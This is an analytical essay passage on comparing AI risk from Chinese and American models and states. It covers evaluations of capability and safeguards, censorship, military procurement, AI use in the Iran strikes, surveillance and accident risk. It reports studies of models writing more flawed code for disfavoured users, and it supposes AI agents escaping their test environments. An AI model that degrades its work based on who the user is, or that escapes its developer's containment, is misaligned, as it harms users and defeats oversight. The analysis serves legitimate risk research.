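CAISI turned off the American models' filters when it measured their capability, because a blocked request doesn't show what a model can do. It turned them back on to measure safeguards, because customers use the models with filters on. It tested the Chinese models without any added filters, as they would run on the computer of someone who downloaded them. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but the choices affect the comparison between countries in two ways.

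The capability results don't measure how much help a criminal would get. The American models scored 76.2% on ExploitBench with their filters off, and ordinary customers can't use them that way. If the filters blocked nine out of ten such attempts (an invented figure) and the criminal found no way around them, the American models' effective score for the criminal would be about 7.6%, less than a quarter of K3's.

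The safeguard results compare a complete American service with a Chinese model on its own. They are a good guide for a company choosing between the two, but an analyst can't use them to determine whether Z.ai is worse than a typical developer of open models at training its models to refuse. In the earlier example of 100 criminals who want help with an attack, the state's open model helped 70, the reference developer's open model helped 65 and the reference developer's closed model helped 15. A tester who compared the state's open model with the closed one would report a difference of 55, of which 50 would come from the release of the weights.

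When a Chinese model is tested through a company's online service, the results can reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. Anzen Research, which audited K3 and published all its logs, warned that this affected some of its refusal figures. CAISI avoids the problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, though it notes that the developers' own services might give different results.

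### Political answers

CAISI also asked the DeepSeek models "politically sensitive questions" (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). These models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American reference models did.

The result depends heavily on the language of the question. In late 2025, CAISI ran a larger version of the test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, counting how many of the party's talking points each answer agreed with. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of them, about the same as R1-0528's. Its answers in English agreed with 7%, and those in Spanish and Arabic with very few. An American company that tested the model only in English might conclude that it was hardly censored, even though Chinese-speaking customers would get answers that agreed with the party more often.

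A test on downloaded weights, like the one CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, probably understates the censorship that people in China see, because it leaves out any filter the company adds to its own website. It does show that some of the censorship is in the model itself, and so in every copy. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, by researchers in a training programme for AI safety, gives examples from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, one of which called the Uighur issue "an outright lie". The researchers propose using such models to test techniques for extracting secrets. That would make little sense unless the models had learned facts that they avoid or deny, in which case biased training data can't fully explain the censorship.

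This difference is the easiest one in these tests to attribute to China, given its content rules. Open release or a small safety team would not explain why a model denies what happened in Xinjiang.

The size of the difference is less certain, because the test looks only for the Chinese government's narratives. An American model that repeated misleading American claims about a war or a surveillance programme would not be marked down. A fairer test would include narratives from several governments, ask about all of them in each language, and use graders who don't know which model wrote which answer. Chinese models would probably still do worse on Chinese subjects, but the current test can't show how American models would do on American ones.

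### Code written for the wrong customer

Two American companies have tested whether Chinese models write worse code for people or causes that Beijing dislikes. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned nothing political, and about 27% of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

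Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes tests that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran on a larger range of models in May 2026. In more than 2,800 trials of four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, the consultancy varied who the user appeared to be, for instance a developer at an American defence contractor or at a Chinese organisation. It also counted how often each model refused a task that touched on a subject such as Taiwanese independence.

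| Model | Flaws in code when the user seemed to work for the US government | Refusals of politically sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | about 130% more | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | smaller increase | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | smaller increase | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | no increase reported; fewest flaws overall | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | fewer | 2% |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including the American one. If the political system made Chinese models write bad code for Americans, it would probably affect Moonshot's model too. DeepSeek's refusal rate was six percentage points from Claude's and 72 from MiniMax's, so a buyer can predict rather little about a model's behavior from the fact that it is Chinese.

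Booz Allen said that its evidence doesn't show back doors or deliberately inserted flaws, and called the results a snapshot from a single experiment. Qwen3-Coder's extra flaws might come from writing longer programs for a government agency than for a generic user, since longer programs have more places for mistakes. Counting flaws per thousand lines would help to check this. The model might also get worse whenever a prompt contains extra detail. Running the same prompts for the governments of Brazil and Germany would show whether this is the case or whether the model treats Americans differently.

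The two studies support each other less than they seem to. Both found that DeepSeek models wrote somewhat less secure code in a political context, but CrowdStrike changed the political subject of the prompt and Booz Allen changed the user's identity, and they tested different versions of the model. A real replication would run CrowdStrike's prompts on the same model, with someone else's tools for finding flaws. Neither firm should run it, because both would gain if customers became more worried. CrowdStrike sells security products. Booz Allen sells AI evaluations and technology work to the government, and recommends that the government block Chinese models by default. These interests don't discredit the results, and Booz Allen did publish the awkward one about Kimi K2.5.

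### Other differences between the models

The Chinese models in these studies differ from the American ones in several ways besides nationality, and release type is probably the most important. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking includes an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, so readers can see how much release type matters. These are the percentages of tasks solved on the evaluation's two cyber tests, with averages calculated from them.

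| Model | Country | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 | 69.6 |
| Opus 4 | US | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 | 56.8 |
| gpt-oss | US | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 | 45.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 | 38.4 |

Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, trails GPT-5 by about 24 points but trails gpt-oss by less than one point, winning one of the two tests and losing the other. GPT-5 and gpt-oss also differ by about 24 points, although the same American company released both in the same month. Two tests aren't many, but most of the apparent gap between countries in this table could be a gap between companies' best closed models and the models they give away.

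Release date matters almost as much, since the best models improve within weeks. The highest American score on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July was 57.2%. In the K3 assessment 15 days later, the leading American models averaged 76.2%. A Chinese model that scored 32% would have been 25 points behind in the first report and 44 points behind in the second.

Part of any difference also comes from the test harness, meaning the tools that testers put around a model and the settings they choose. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the first of those reports and 24.4% in the second. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. It attributes the unusually low scores it measured on SWE-bench Verified to its own instructions, tools and limits on how much the model can write. The comparison is still fair if every model gets an equally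 suitable harness. But an American laboratory that has spent years working with a national institute can point out a bad setting before the results are published, while a company in Beijing may hear about it only afterwards.

Adjusting for developers' size is harder, because CAISI's tests include no small American or European developer for comparison. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, while OpenAI's was in the billions.

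### A better comparison

A better design would start from one pathway, such as criminals using a downloaded model, and compare pairs of models that are alike in every relevant way except their country of origin. CAISI has already done something similar for prices. It compared the best DeepSeek model with GPT-5-mini, an American model that performed similarly, and found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average. It could compare the safeguards of matched models in the same way.

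Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss would make a reasonable first pair. Both have open weights, their average cyber scores are similar, and their developers released them three months apart. The tester would run both on its own servers with the same tools and budget, in English and Chinese. It would send the same malicious requests to both models as released, then again with an identical filter on each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that K2 Thinking helped with 70% of the requests and gpt-oss with 60%. The ten-point difference couldn't come from open weights, a large gap in cyber skills or the filter. It could still come from the companies' resources, since OpenAI is far richer than Moonshot.

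To separate the effect of the company from the effect of the country, the tester needs several developers on each side, and running more prompts can't make up for having too few. In Booz Allen's tests, the four Chinese models refused 43.5% of the sensitive tasks on average, with individual rates from 8% to 80%. Even if Booz Allen had measured each rate perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for the average Chinese coding model would run from roughly zero to 92%. The calculation is crude, but it shows how little four developers can establish about a country. The French company Mistral and smaller American developers would be useful additions to the non-Chinese side, especially as some of them are closer to Z.ai in size.

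The best Chinese models will often have no close match from another country. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, so there was no equally good non-Chinese open model to pair it with. CAISI and UK AISI both put it level with Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, but Opus 4.6 is closed and came out four months earlier. An analyst could wait for another country's developers to catch up, but by then those developers would know more about safeguards, and their model might be safer for that reason alone. The less bad option is probably to compare older pairs of models and check whether the difference between countries stays steady as models improve.

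Matching can also remove differences that the state caused. A joint report by two committee chairmen, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy backed by state money and policy. If that is right, comparing only open models hides part of what the Chinese state has done, so the analyst should also compare the Chinese models with closed ones.

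The difference that remains after matching is one of behaviour, such as a gap of ten percentage points in the rate of helpful answers. An analyst can use this difference to adjust the second step of the causal chain, in which an attack succeeds that would have failed without the model. The analyst estimates the harm from the extra attacks separately.

CAISI may not do this work. Its job is to compare American AI with that of "adversaries", and when it published the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". The centre has since changed its name and lost its director, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Associated Press also wrote that the centre has stopped publishing research. Congress was already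 asking about missing reports in August, yet CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. If the centre publishes its findings about Chinese models but not about American ones, outsiders won't be able to compare them. AISI may be better placed to do this work, because it has about eight times CAISI's budget and no instruction to prove that one side is ahead.

Even the best test covers only the situations that somebody thought to try. The House committee's report warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and a model from either China or the United States could behave well until a particular customer's name appears in its input. If outsiders have downloaded a model's weights, they can at least keep testing the same copy for years, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it at any time.

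## Estimating the risk from what the state does with AI

A test can show that a model would help someone break into a hospital's network, but the harm also depends on whether an army, a police force or an intelligence service uses it that way. Most of these organizations fought, watched people and spied long before they had AI, so an estimate of the risk from their AI should count only the harm they would not have done without it.

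### The formulas for threat and risk

Security analysts often describe a threat as capability combined with intent. The political scientist J. David Singer wrote this as a multiplication in 1958:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer multiplies capability by intent, so a state poses no threat if it lacks either the means or the wish to attack. He was explaining how governments come to feel threatened, so both factors are one side's guesses about the other. They also have no units. An analyst could score a country 8 out of 10 for capability and 5 for intent, but the product, 40, isn't a probability.

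The US Department of Homeland Security has used a more practical formula for terrorism:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat here means the chance that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. If there is a 10% chance that attackers try to shut down a hospital this year, a 30% chance that they succeed if they try, and $50 million of damage if they succeed, the expected loss is $1.5 million. (The values in this and the worked examples below are invented.) Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor* pointed out that past attacks are a poor guide to threat because terrorists adapt and invent new methods.

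Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula can lead governments to spend money on the wrong defences. One reason is that the factors affect each other. Suppose attackers have an 8% chance of trying to break into hospital A this year and would succeed 60% of the time, while the figures for hospital B are 2% and 50%. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.048 at A and 0.01 at B, a total of 0.058. If better defences at A cut the attackers' success rate there to 20% and nothing else changes, the total falls to 0.026. But attackers who notice the new defences may turn to B. If the 8% and the 2% change places, the total falls only to 0.044, less than half the reduction calculated by assuming that the attackers' choices stay the same.

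Cox preferred a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best after that response. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes his view that such models are practical. But they assume the defender knows what the attacker wants, which is often the hardest thing to find out about a foreign intelligence service. The objection still applies to states, because a Chinese intelligence service that American companies block from their models can download a Chinese one. An analyst who lowers one factor therefore has to reconsider the others.

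Neither formula has a term for AI, so the analyst has to run the calculation several times to find what AI adds, as in the following example of an intelligence service that breaks into foreign networks.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service has no advanced AI | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| It uses AI as a typical government would | 125 | 24% | 30 |
| It uses AI as it actually does | 150 | 24% | 36 |

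AI accounts for only 16 of the service's 36 break-ins, and only six of those 16 are specific to how this state uses AI. In the middle row, the spies and targets are the same, and only how the spies use AI is different.

Nobody has real values for such a table for any country. The available evidence is purchases, press reports, statistical studies, company disclosures and leaks, and each is misleading in a different way.

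### What the Chinese army has asked for

Some of the most detailed evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the People's Liberation Army's own requests for proposals. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 requests published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests related to AI, had the model translate them, and read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese where it mattered.

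The army wanted AI for a wide range of uses. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and many were for ways to detect submarines in sonar data. Another described a "fake sample library" of video, audio and images in at least ten languages, which operators could use to put one person's face on another's body. The army also wanted portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, and software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media.

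These are requests, and Probasco and colleagues don't know which ones led to a working system. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experiments. The sample leaves out classified purchases and may include things that aren't AI, since some of the "algorithms" for tracking satellites could be ordinary orbital mechanics. Probasco and colleagues didn't count requests by type, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so readers can't tell what fraction concerned deepfakes or submarines. The work is also hard for others to check because it doesn't cite individual requests, which are sensitive and no longer online, though the researchers invite readers with questions to contact them.

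Contracts are better evidence of use than requests are. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analyses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. The ratio of these notices to the 9,000 requests, about a third, is not a reliable success rate, because the army may not publish an award for every request it fills, and a company that wins a contract can still deliver something useless.

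Other armies would also want most of what this army wants. Probasco and colleagues mention similar decision systems in the United States, Israel and Ukraine, and note that other militaries also want to track ships by combining data from many sensors. The deepfake kits for Tibet are a better candidate for a state-specific risk. Another candidate is the army's distrust of its own officers' judgement, which is part of why it wants machines to help with decisions. That distrust might lead it to give a machine's advice more weight than most armies would, and so make it more likely to act on a false alarm. But we can't tell from a procurement notice how much weight a commander will give to the advice.

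A list of 9,000 Chinese requests looks alarming partly because nobody has compared it with an American one. A useful next step would be to apply the same keywords and language model to the Pentagon's public requests.

### American targeting in Iran

There is evidence that the United States has used AI in a war. When American and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, the Americans used the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the data company Palantir that includes Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which cites the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them by importance, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said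 humans would always make the final decisions, but AI could do in seconds work that takes hours or days.

It is hard to say how much of the campaign was due to AI. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. But Cooper called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the Iraq war in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If the American military managed more than half as much in 2003, before Maven existed, AI can't have multiplied the total force by ten. The two claims probably measure different things. Planners had months to choose targets in Iraq, so the tenfold increase may describe how quickly the military can find new targets, while the number of aircraft and missiles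 still limits how many it can hit.

The worst known mistake of the war shows the same difficulty. An American cruise missile probably hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 165 people, most of them girls aged seven to 12, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of the American reporting. People familiar with the preliminary findings said the strike relied on outdated coordinates from military intelligence. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

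Old coordinates could have led to the missile strike on the school even if people had planned the war without AI. AI may still have contributed if it sped up planning and left less time to check the coordinates. Defense One (2026) warned that the Pentagon's push for speed could overwhelm its planners' ability to validate data. AI could also prevent such mistakes. The school's murals were visible in satellite images, so a system that compared old coordinates with new images might have caught the error.

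Suppose that 0.2% of target records contain an error this serious, that unhurried reviewers catch 90% of the errors, and that hurried ones catch 70%. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. With hurried reviewers, about 7.8 of those strikes would be mistakes. If the military would have hit the same 13,000 targets without AI, only more slowly, unhurried reviewers would have let 2.6 mistakes through, so AI accounts for 5.2 of the 7.8. If the military could have hit only 1,300 targets without AI, unhurried reviewers would have let 0.26 mistakes through, so AI accounts for about 7.5. A record of every strike wouldn't settle which estimate is right, because it wouldn't show what the United States would have done without Maven.

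AI might also affect the decision to fight. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers passing through the Strait of Hormuz. If the promise of fast targeting made the White House more willing to start the war, AI would be partly responsible for all of the war's deaths, far more than those due to targeting errors. Feldstein doesn't claim this, and governments started wars on bad assumptions long before AI.

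The war also provides one case of an American company refusing its government. Anthropic wouldn't remove the limits that stop Claude from being used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Money.bg reported, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours before the bombing, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) reports that the military used it in the strikes anyway, because removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months. Anthropic sued the government, which a Chinese company in its position probably couldn't do. But one case is too few to estimate how often American companies would refuse.

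Outsiders know about Claude's role because American reporters found out, an admiral talked about AI in public and a chief executive answered questions. The Chinese army hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and if it did, reporters would find it much harder to cover. So evidence about the United States tends to concern what its military has done, while evidence about China tends to concern what its army would like to do. Comparing the two directly could make the United States look more reckless and China more ambitious, even though much of the difference comes from what each country lets people see.

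### Surveillance and protest in China

The best attempt to measure what AI adds to a state's conduct is *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of policing in China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. It tests whether unrest leads local governments to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. It combines nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest, from a database that extracts events from news reports.

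Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after an incident of unrest. That alone doesn't prove that the unrest caused the purchases, because officials who expect trouble might buy the technology just as people start to protest. The economists therefore used the weather, since rain keeps people off the streets but there is no obvious reason for it to change what a police department buys. They found that purchases also rose after unrest that the weather had made more likely, so the unrest was probably the cause.

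The economists used the weather again to test whether the technology suppresses protest. Good weather usually brings more protest, but the increase was smaller in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that had bought little. They concluded that the technology does suppress protest. They also found that companies produced roughly 50% more software in the two years after winning their first such contract, so the state's demand for surveillance seems to help the industry improve.

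This study is more convincing than a list of purchases, but its evidence for suppression is indirect. Local governments also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, and some of the effect could come from better cameras or more active police. The incidents come from news reports, so the study would overstate the effect if places that invest in surveillance also become better at keeping protests out of the news. The data also end before modern chatbots and agents arrived, and facial recognition is a narrow tool, not advanced AI in the sense used here. The result shows that AI can help a state suppress protest, but not how much a general-purpose model would add.

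Even a precise estimate of AI's effect in one state would need to be compared with its effect under other governments. Suppose a state wrongly detains 100 people per million each year without AI and 130 with it, but would detain 110 if it used AI as a typical government does. AI then adds 30 detentions, of which 20 are specific to the state. Comparing the 130 with another country's 15 would wrongly attribute 115 detentions to the state's AI, when 85 of them would have happened without it.

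*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later working paper by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years when they had unrest. It found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States, a comparison that few results in the field include. The paper doesn't show how much repression the Chinese exports caused, since a government facing protests might have found another supplier or hired more police without them.

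### Company reports and leaks

AI companies sometimes catch state agencies using their models and publish their findings. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to the company, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude's output also sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work. In 2026, Anthropic reported that an adversary linked to Iran had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

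Reports like these are some of the only direct evidence of intelligence services using AI. They also complicate the comparison between worlds with and without the state's AI, because neither operation required the state to build advanced AI. Iran has no leading AI developer, and the Chinese group used an American model. If China built no advanced AI, its spies could still use Claude until Anthropic caught them. An analyst should therefore say whether the state in the comparison world only builds no advanced AI or also uses none. The table of break-ins above assumes it also uses none. If it builds none but can still use other countries' models, some of the AI-assisted hacking becomes part of the background risk, and chip controls would not prevent it.

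A company can report only the operations it detects on its own platform. Suppose American companies report 12 operations by one state in a year. If 50% of that state's operations use their models and the companies detect 40% of those, the true number is 60. If only 10% use their models and the companies detect 20% of those, the true number is 600. A rise in reported cases could mean more attacks or better detection, and a fall could mean that the hackers have switched to a downloaded model, which nobody monitors.

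The reports are even less useful for comparing states. American agencies are customers of American AI companies, and a company is unlikely to publish a report on an American operation that it has a contract to support. Chinese developers publish few or no such reports. Counting published cases would therefore make it look as if the United States hardly ever uses AI for hacking, which is hard to believe.

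Leaks can reveal work that companies don't publish. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described a large set of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. They said GoLaxy used AI to run propaganda campaigns with realistic fake personas. The documents included profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and described work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied the account.

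A company's internal documents can be genuine but exaggerated. Someone trying to sell a propaganda system has good reason to claim that it works, and a profile of a member of Congress doesn't show that anyone tried to influence them. To estimate harm, an analyst would need to know how many people saw the messages, how many changed their minds, and how many would have done so after reading propaganda written by people. Leaks also happen by chance. Edward Snowden's documents revealed a great deal about American surveillance up to 2013, but nobody has leaked anything similar about how American agencies use modern AI. The lack of an American leak like GoLaxy's is therefore only weak evidence that no similar American work exists.

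The army's requests and the leaked documents support each other to some extent. The requests for deepfake libraries and for tools to map online communities show that there is a buyer for what GoLaxy is said to sell. Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence than another source of the same kind, but both of these sources are evidence of demand and preparation, and neither measures an effect on anyone.

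### From a small war to a large one

The largest possible harm from military AI is a war between great powers, and there are no past cases to count. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) asked whether smaller conflicts, such as civil wars and proxy wars, deserve more attention as a source of catastrophe as AI improves. Their method could be adapted to measure the risk from one state, though that wasn't their aim.

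Their model of direct escalation multiplies four factors:

risk = R_conflict × R_involvement × R_escalation × (1 − R_de-escalation)

R_conflict is the frequency of smaller conflicts that could draw in great powers. R_involvement is the chance that great powers back opposite sides, R_escalation is the chance that this pushes them towards fighting each other, and R_de-escalation is the chance that diplomacy or restraint stops them. Kempkey and colleagues label the result the probability of a great-power war given a smaller conflict, but because the product includes the frequency of smaller conflicts, it is the expected number of great-power wars over the period.

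The historical evidence for the factors is uneven. Studies of alliances found that states honoured between 23% and 30% of all treaty obligations, but about 75% of specific military commitments. Great powers' promises to defend an ally failed to prevent escalation in 41.4% of 58 cases. Yet none of the dozens of proxy conflicts of the Cold War led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. If there were 50 such conflicts, that record is consistent with a chance of direct war of up to about 6% in each. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the record to successful crisis management, which relied on communication channels between the two governments and on having hours to decide. They worry that AI will reduce that time to seconds. This is plausible, but as they acknowledge, AI could also help governments detect false alarms.

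A separate model covers indirect effects, such as a proxy war that sours relations or gives armies a place to test new weapons:

risk = instability multiplier × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

A multiplier of 1 means that smaller conflicts make no difference. Suppose there are five crises in a decade, each with a 1% chance of war, and the multiplier is 1.2. The expected number of wars is 0.06, but smaller conflicts add only 0.01 of that, because the expected number would be 0.05 without them. It is easy to attribute the full 0.06 to smaller conflicts by mistake.

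Kempkey and colleagues don't put numbers into either model, and their verbal judgements can't be multiplied together to get a risk. They use the scale of British intelligence assessments, in which "likely or probable" means 55% to 75% and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. For instance, they judge it "likely" that the escalation rate will rise as AI advances. This describes their confidence that the rate will rise, not the size of the rise, which could be from 5% to 5.1% or from 5% to 50%. They warn readers about this. But several of their judgements on great-power war use the phrase "somewhat likely", which isn't on the British scale and so has no range.

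For terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the rate of attempts, the success rate and the severity, which is close to the Homeland Security formula and open to Cox's objection. One of their examples shows how easily a cause can be misattributed. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. People linked to the cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the growth in attacks came before those reports. They also point out that human skill, not AI, has spread so far.

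For loss of control, they decline to use even a rough formula, because the mechanisms are too speculative and numbers would give false precision. They instead describe ways war might lead to loss of control, such as pressure to deploy a system before anyone has tested it properly. They then assess whether each link is plausible, how severe the outcome would be, and whether smaller conflicts add any risk beyond that from great-power conflict. That restraint seems right, but it means that any total of their results will leave out a possibly large risk.

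An analyst could apply the method to one state's military AI by keeping the escalation model and filling in its values for each of the three worlds. These values are invented and cover a decade in which China might be drawn into a war with the United States.

| World | Smaller conflicts | Powers back opposite sides | Escalation | De-escalation fails | Expected wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China has no military AI | 10 | 30% | 5% | 10% | 0.0150 |
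| China uses military AI as a typical great power would | 10 | 30% | 6% | 12% | 0.0216 |
| China uses military AI as it actually does | 10 | 30% | 6% | 14% | 0.0252 |

For numbers this small, the expected number of wars is nearly the same as the probability of one. China's military AI adds about one percentage point to the risk of war, and roughly a third of that is specific to China. Most of the 2.5% has nothing to do with Chinese AI. The last factor, the rate at which diplomacy fails, needs particular care because raising it from 12% to 14% produces all of the state-specific risk in this example, and no historian could detect a difference that small.

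The factors also depend on each other. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a great power deeply involved in a proxy war may try harder to keep its role deniable, which would reduce the chance of escalation. If AI makes such involvement cheaper, R_involvement might rise while R_escalation falls, and an analyst who changed only the first would overstate the risk. Experts could estimate the factors together for a specific dispute, such as the one between China and the Philippines in the South China Sea, where a clash could bring in the United States under its defence treaty with the Philippines.

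For a single state, their question about what smaller conflicts add becomes the earlier question of whether a typical government's AI would pose the same risk. Testing weapons through allies might be specific to China, although the United States also tests weapons in other countries' wars. Responsibility can also be harder to assign when one state's weapons use another's technology. Russia's Lancet attack drones use modules from the American company Nvidia to recognise targets, yet few people would call the drones' strikes in Ukraine an American AI risk.

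Running the calculation for the United States would mean changing American military AI and leaving China's as it is. The 1.5% in the table's first row already includes any risk that American AI adds.

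## Estimating how a state's institutions change accident and loss-of-control risk

AI can also do serious harm that neither the state nor anyone else wants. An agent might escape the computer where its developer is testing it, or an automated system might shut down part of a power grid by mistake. Although analysts usually treat accidents and loss of control as general risks because they come from the technology, a state's institutions can raise or lower these risks by changing how carefully developers work, how openly people can discuss accidents, how hard everyone is racing, and how quickly someone notices and contains a failure.

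The channels can offset each other. Suppose the reference developer's agents escape from tests 20 times a year and 1% of the escapes do serious harm, which gives 0.2 serious accidents a year. (These values and those in later examples are invented.) Suppose a state's developers have 24 escapes a year because they are less careful, but its officials can shut down a data centre within minutes, so only 0.75% of the escapes do serious harm. The state then has 0.18 serious accidents a year, so its state-specific risk is slightly negative despite its less careful developers.

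### The case that China raises the risk

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, sorts the causes of AI catastrophes into four groups: new capabilities, technical failures, the use of AI inside complex systems, and the conditions in which people develop AI. The first three would be much the same in any country. Drexel and Withers think China stands out in the fourth, which includes competition, poor safety cultures and too little safety research. They conclude that there is an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China".

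They give three main reasons. The Chinese government is pushing hard to lead the world in AI by 2030, and some of its earlier campaigns to force growth, such as the Great Leap Forward, ended in disaster. It has repeatedly mismanaged crises, including COVID-19. It also censors information about accidents. They add that countries slightly behind in a technology race have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up.

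Censorship matters because it can keep developers from learning from each other's failures. If five companies test agents behind the same faulty barrier, and the first to see an agent escape tells nobody, the other four may not discover the fault until their own agents escape. Hannah Kelley, who worked with Drexel on a related article, made a similar point in China-Russia Report's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. She didn't think optimism about AI was dangerous by itself, though about four in five Chinese people are more optimistic than worried about it, compared with 35% of Americans. She was more concerned about a loose safety culture and "state-induced disaster amnesia".

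The evidence on crisis management is less one-sided. Swaine (2020) studied how the central government handled COVID-19 and found that, with a major exception, it generally followed its established procedures, ultimately to good effect. He wrote that the system generally works very effectively "once set in motion", so the difficulty may be in starting it. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new illness. A delay of days could do more harm in an AI incident than in an epidemic, because an AI agent copying itself between computers could spread much faster than a virus.

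*Catalyzing Crisis* doesn't say how large an "outsized" likelihood is, and a list of Chinese disasters can't show that China is worse than a typical country. American companies hide dangers too. Boeing pilots misled regulators about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators, courts and the press exposed what had happened, which supports Drexel and Withers on the value of openness, but they did so only after the second crash. The report also dates from June 2024, before much of China's current work on AI safety, although CNAS (2025) still described China's AI safety culture as the more dangerous one.

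### Chinese rules and safety research

Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have generally required a company to assess the security of a chatbot and file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The United States has no equivalent national filing requirement. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, described the assessment requirements and the policies of six provincial-level governments. The provincial policies mainly promote AI development but also mention safety testing.

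Filing gives officials a list of services and a chance to stop one before launch. It probably does more to prevent forbidden political answers than loss of control, since many of the required tests concern content. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't cover an agent that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

Official Chinese interest in loss of control has grown from a low base. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, a November 2025 report by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority" because CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term, though the harm would be very severe. The report also found that Chinese safety tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and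 malicious intent. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

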